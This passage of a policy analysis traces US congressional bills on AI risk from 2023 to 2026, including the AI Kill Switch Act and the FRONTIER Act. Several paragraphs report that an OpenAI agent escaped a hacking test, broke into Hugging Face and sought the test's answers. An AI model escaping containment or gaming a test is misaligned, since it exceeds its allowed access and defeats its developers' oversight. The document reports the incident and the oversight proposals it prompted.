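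Lieu emphasized the other danger, engineered pandemics, more in his later remarks. Altman had mentioned new biological agents in his testimony, but Lieu cited Esvelt's experiment with students at MIT. Members were also seeing for themselves that AI was improving. The extinction statement may have made it more acceptable for politicians to talk about AI destroying the world, because so many leading scientists had signed it. That would explain why Lieu's language changed more than his policies.

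A Senate proposal resembled Altman's more closely. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee that heard him, later proposed an independent body to license advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. They had heard Altman, Marcus and Montgomery discuss the idea in detail, although that doesn't prove Altman persuaded them.

In *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (2023), Anna Lenhart, a former congressional aide who followed AI legislation, compared the new bills with those from the previous Congress and found a wider change in how members described risks. The older bills mostly dealt with what people had begun to call "near-term risks", such as discrimination, loss of privacy, manipulation and the market power of large companies. In the 2023 bills, members also seemed to acknowledge existential risks, including that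 a highly capable AI could escape human control. Lenhart called the overall approach "scattered". She thought members were using commissions and reports partly to prepare for long-term threats, which seemed reasonable to her at that stage.

Lieu's commission bill fits this description. It called for "long-term guardrails" and advice on overseeing powerful general-purpose systems, but did not mention extinction in the commission's main duties. Lenhart first published her comparison in August, two months after the extinction statement. The timing is consistent with the statement having an effect, but ChatGPT's popularity could have produced the same change.

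### Did talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often objected that the extinction statement would distract from the harm AI was already doing. The week after the statement came out, *Existential Risk?*, a letter published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, called for a conversation about "realistic risks" instead. For a similar reason, Obernolte told colleagues to forget about killer robots and think about data privacy.

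The Center for AI Safety had anticipated this objection. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it called it crucial to address the harms people were already experiencing. Hendrycks argued that governments should address the risk of extinction at the same time as immediate problems such as misinformation. He pointed out that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and said it was not too early to set up institutions for AI.

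Hendrycks is right that people can worry about both extinction and present harms, but Congress has limited time, and a hearing about extinction could take the place of one about biased hiring software. Lieu told Brookings that members were "just trying to stop stupid stuff from happening right now", such as a government shutdown.

There is little sign that the extinction warnings drew Lieu's own work away from present harms. After he signed the statement on extinction risk, he kept promoting limits on facial recognition, and at Brookings he called widespread harms such as bias the hardest to deal with. Other members reintroduced older bills on algorithms and online platforms, according to Lenhart. Present harms therefore stayed on the agenda in 2023, though bills are easy to introduce and are weak evidence of which problems got the most attention.

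### From warnings to incidents

When Altman next testified, in May 2025, his message was very different. He told a Senate committee that the United States needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" in its competition with China. Altman had brought up AI safety dozens of times in 2023 but hardly mentioned it now, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*

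Lieu did not follow him, and said in July 2026 that he was "still freaked out by AI" and that it had advanced much faster than he had thought possible (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI*, 2026).

A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from a test of its hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lieu explained in *AI is already too powerful* (2026) that the agent had gone looking for the answers to the test. This was close to the kind of danger he had left out in 2023, because the AI had done something its developers did not intend.

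Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes how its shutdown rules would work:

- It covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If a company offers such a system to others, it must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.
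- Companies must report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.
- Before the department orders a slowdown or shutdown, it must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
- Companies that break the rules face fines of up to $2 million a day, and ten times as much if they ignore an emergency order.

One trigger for an order is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Lieu also wanted the government to have a more direct power than it had. In June 2026, the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Roll Call reported that Anthropic had to suspend access for everyone because it could not check users' nationalities in real time.

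Rep. Ted Lieu's office said the bill dealt with the problems behind both incidents. That is doubtful in OpenAI's case. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents outside structured testing, but the Hugging Face breach began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Companies often test their most powerful models before releasing them, so this could be a serious gap.

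ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, supported the bill but said more work would be needed to address the risk of extinction. Lieu does not go as far as some of these campaigners. In a CNN interview in September, he gave a grim account of what might happen if people lost control of AI, but he rejected a temporary ban on superintelligence, according to Raw Story's *‘Yikes!' CNN anchor alarmed by lawmaker's warning about brewing 'apocalypse'* (2026).

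By late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. When they take control of the House in January 2027, he will have more influence over which bills reach the floor.

Obernolte now talks about catastrophic risk too. On the day Lieu introduced his bill, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which he said would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" while giving developers clear rules. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to publish information about them, submit to independent audits and report serious safety incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. In 2023, he said Congress must decide what it was afraid of before it regulated. The bill is consistent with that principle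 because it identifies a danger and the companies most likely to cause it.

Lieu and Obernolte still disagree about how much freedom to leave the states. In December 2025, Lieu said federal rules could replace state ones once Congress set a "reasonable standard". But he objected when Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft in June 2026 that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. He argued that nobody knew what AI would look like in three years, so federal law should set a minimum and let states go further. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would also have stopped states from adding certain requirements for AI developers. In November, Trahan proposed keeping state laws that offer more protection.

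On 19 November, Beyer published an outline of a third bill, the SAFE AI Act, with Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. The bill would require safety plans and incident reports from the leading AI companies, and create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer said that "recent AI incidents and the growing chorus of warnings from experts" had made the task urgent.

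## Which bills did caucus members introduce, and what became of them?

None of the five bills described below became law on its own. Caucus leaders or Lieu sponsored three, on nuclear weapons, research computing and transparency. The other two, on political advertising and biological weapons, addressed dangers that Lieu also raised. The CREATE AI Act got furthest. It would have given researchers shared computing power and data without placing any duties on AI companies.

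### How many AI bills were there?

Members of Congress introduced AI bills roughly twice as fast in the first half of 2023 as in the previous Congress. Harris (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, found at least 40 bills by June that focused on AI or had a provision about it, compared with at least 75 in the previous Congress's full two years. Congress enacted six of those 75, or 8%, and none of the 40. Six months is too short to judge a Congress, and most bills on any subject fail.

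Many of the 40 bills had little to do with regulating AI. They covered subjects such as weather modelling, wildfire detection, precision agriculture and airport safety. The count also stopped in June, before members had introduced three of the five bills discussed here.

Lenhart used different criteria for the list of generative AI proposals she kept that year. She left out bills on intellectual property, semiconductor supply, media literacy, financial services and the workforce, but included older privacy and platform bills that had not been revised to address generative AI, and two Senate frameworks that were not yet bills. Trackers can also differ on whether to count companion bills, which are the same proposal introduced in both chambers, as one bill or two.

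### What the bills would have done

Lieu, Beyer and Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act in the House on 26 April 2023, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, led it in the Senate, according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) would have banned the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that was not under "meaningful human control". The ban would also have covered autonomous systems that select nuclear targets, according to the summary in AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

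This is a clear rule about a danger that almost everyone wants to avoid, but it is hard to decide how much control is meaningful. An officer with a few minutes to approve a computer's recommendation might have little choice, and a ban on autonomous launches doesn't stop AI from producing the warning that leads a president to order a launch.

Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat who held no office in the caucus, introduced the REAL Political Advertisements Act (H.R. 3044), and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota led the Senate version. The bill would have required political advertisements to state clearly and conspicuously if they contained images or video footage made wholly or partly by generative AI. Campaigns could still have run deceptive advertisements as long as they labelled them. As Lenhart describes the bill, the requirement covered only images and video, so a radio advertisement with a cloned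 voice would apparently not have needed a label.

The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (H.R. 4704) would have required the federal official in charge of preparing for health emergencies to assess whether people could use AI to develop new pathogens or chemical weapons. The assessment would have covered accidental and deliberate misuse of AI, including the models behind chatbots and models that anyone can download. Markey and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, sponsored the Senate version and a separate bill requiring a public health strategy for such threats. Neither bill would have required AI companies to test or change their models. Lenhart, writing about studies like these, warned Congress not to ask underfunded agencies to repeat work they were already doing.

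All four leaders of the AI Caucus backed the CREATE AI Act (H.R. 5077) in July. It would have set up a National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers. As Harris noted, advanced AI often needs so much of both that few organisations outside a handful of technology companies can develop it. The bill was therefore close to the "public counterweight" that Auchincloss had asked for in January. It also suited a caucus that could not agree on regulation, because both supporters and opponents of a new agency could want universities to have better computers.

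Beyer and Eshoo introduced the last of the five on 22 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023) concerned foundation models, which companies train on broad data and then use as the basis for chatbots and other products. It would have told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to set standards for what the companies behind these models must publish. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, that included:

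- the training data, and how the company managed it
- what the model could do, and its limitations
- how it performed on various benchmarks

The commission would have consulted other agencies, updated the standards regularly and enforced them. Tech Policy Press' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023) adds that the rules would have covered the data a model collects while people use it.

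One purpose of the information was to help copyright owners decide whether to take action to protect their work, according to the announcement carried by the Falls Church News-Press (2023). A writer who suspects that a company trained a model on her books has little evidence if the company keeps its training data secret. How much she would have learned depended on the commission, since a general description of the data would not have shown whether it included her books.

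The bill also filled a gap that Lenhart had noticed in August. The previous Congress had seen its first proposals on algorithmic transparency, but none had specific rules on training data for general-purpose AI. Lenhart wondered whether rules for generative AI would appear in the next few months. Beyer and Eshoo introduced theirs four months later, but passing them was much harder.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Method | Outcome in the 118th Congress |
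|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, H.R. 2894 | Lieu, Beyer, Buck | Ban on federal spending | Sent to the Armed Services and Foreign Affairs committees, 26 April 2023 |
| REAL Political Advertisements Act, H.R. 3044 | Clarke; Klobuchar in the Senate | Label on advertisements | Introduced in May 2023, not enacted |
| AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, H.R. 4704 | Markey and Budd in the Senate | Government study | Introduced in July 2023, not enacted |
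| CREATE AI Act, H.R. 5077 | Backed by all four caucus leaders | Shared computing and data | Approved by the Science Committee, September 2024 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 6881 | Beyer, Eshoo | Disclosure rules from the FTC | Sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee, 22 December 2023 |

LegiScan's *US HB2894* (2023) lists no action on the nuclear bill after the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50 lists none on the transparency bill after its referral.

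Congress often passes AI provisions inside much larger laws, so a bill's own record may not show whether its provisions were enacted. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which set up the government's programme of AI research, was part of that year's defence authorisation act. The Advancing American AI Act, on the government's own use of AI, passed in a later one. According to Lenhart, most provisions for task forces, councils and reports become law in such packages. The nuclear ban and the biosecurity study could plausibly have passed this way, and the last actions in the table do not rule out that a larger law used some of their ideas.

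### Why so little passed

Divided government made every bill harder to pass, and House Democrats were in the minority. This probably hurt the transparency bill, which two Democrats introduced at the end of the year. It explains less about the fate of the nuclear bill, which had a Republican sponsor, or the CREATE AI Act, which Republicans Obernolte and McCaul supported.

Events in 2026 also count against this explanation. Republicans by then held the House, the Senate and the presidency, and AI was a far bigger issue. Yet Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September. That count evidently left out a bill on data centers' energy costs that the House had passed the day before, so the count in 2026 also depended on how an AI bill was defined.

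Beyer and Lieu both said in early 2023 that Congress should learn about AI before legislating on it, which helps explain why members introduced so few bills with strict duties for companies. But bills to study AI stalled too, including Lieu's commission bill, which never got out of committee, and the biosecurity bill, which proposed only a study. The House task force did publish recommendations, but less than three weeks before the Congress ended, so the House had little time to act on them.

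Members also had other urgent business in 2023, including a threatened government shutdown and a change of Speaker. A crowded schedule better explains the CREATE AI Act's failure than a dispute over regulation does, since the bill didn't regulate anyone. It cleared committee about two months before a presidential election but never reached the House floor or became part of a larger law.

Disagreement over regulation matters most for the bills that would have put duties on companies. In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved ten AI bills, eight unanimously and two with one vote against, according to the committee's Republicans. But almost all of them would fund research and education or ask NIST, the government's standards institute, for voluntary guidance. One of them, the READ AI Models Act, which would create voluntary templates for documenting AI models, passed 35 to 0. Beyer's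 bill, which would make much of the same documentation compulsory, has not had similar success.

Funding was probably a problem even for bills that everyone supported. At the same meeting, Obernolte proposed raising the authorised budget of the government's AI standards center to $100 million, and separately letting it hire enough technical experts to do its job. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills* lists both amendments as withdrawn. Members withdraw amendments for many reasons, but Obernolte, who chaired the 2024 task force and had said regulators needed more resources, could not get either amendment added to a bill that passed 29–0.

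### The bills that came back

The CREATE AI Act was also among the ten. Obernolte offered a revised text of the new version, H.R. 2385, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, added a requirement that the shared resources be compatible with one another. The committee then passed the bill 29 to 0. The previous version had reached the same stage in September 2024, but with less time left before that Congress ended.

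Beyer introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 26 March 2026. The 2023 bill's official purpose was to have the FTC establish "standards" for publishing information about training data and algorithms. The new bill changes "standards" to "requirements". The earlier bill already gave the commission enforcement powers, so the change may clarify the rule rather than toughen it.

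### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's bill on the most advanced models began as part of a much larger proposal. Their June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, was 269 pages long and also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours. On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with three sponsors from each party.

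The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, measured over the previous three years:

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above the computing threshold | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
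| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; pay for a yearly independent audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. Companies that break the transparency and reporting rules could pay up to $1 million per day of violation.

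In the yearly audit, an auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could still pass. A licensed verifier judges whether the plan and the company's safeguards are good enough, and must also look at models that the company uses only internally. The verifier is the stronger check, but only the very largest developers would need one.

The verifier would also have to apply a difficult test. A company's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a new model will help kill 50 people, and a company that expects its model to cure diseases could use the test to justify a serious risk. The verifier's independence helps, and the government could revoke the verifier's license if the models it approved proved not to be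 safe enough.

Another weakness is that the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers find ways to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law, and Congress would have to amend it to cover them.

The FRONTIER Act is a compromise on the question that divided caucus members in 2023. It creates neither a new bureaucracy nor a universal licensing requirement, both of which Obernolte had opposed. But it would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and license the verifiers, and it would forbid large developers to build or run a frontier model without registering first. To register, a company would pay a fee and provide details such as its owners and contacts, but it would not need government approval for the model. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a company to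 suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. The bill would give the federal government much more power than Obernolte seemed willing to support three years earlier, though it applies to very few companies.

It would not replace Beyer's transparency bill. Companies would have to publish a model's intended uses, languages and risk assessments, but not details of its training data, which copyright owners wanted. They could also redact trade secrets if they explained why and gave the government the full version.

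OpenAI had disclosed its agent's escape that same week, and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited it as the kind of incident companies should not keep secret (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the escape, because it counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, with no exception for models a company is still testing. But a company would report an escape only after it happened. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, called the bill "not perfect" when he introduced it, and by late August he wanted to add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

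Subramanyam hoped for a committee vote in September. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the main responsibility for the bill. Unlike Beyer and Eshoo's bill, it therefore had the advantage of a lead sponsor from the majority party on the right committee. In early September, however, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill's referral on 23 July as the last action. That month, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and President Trump as opposed to regulation. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.
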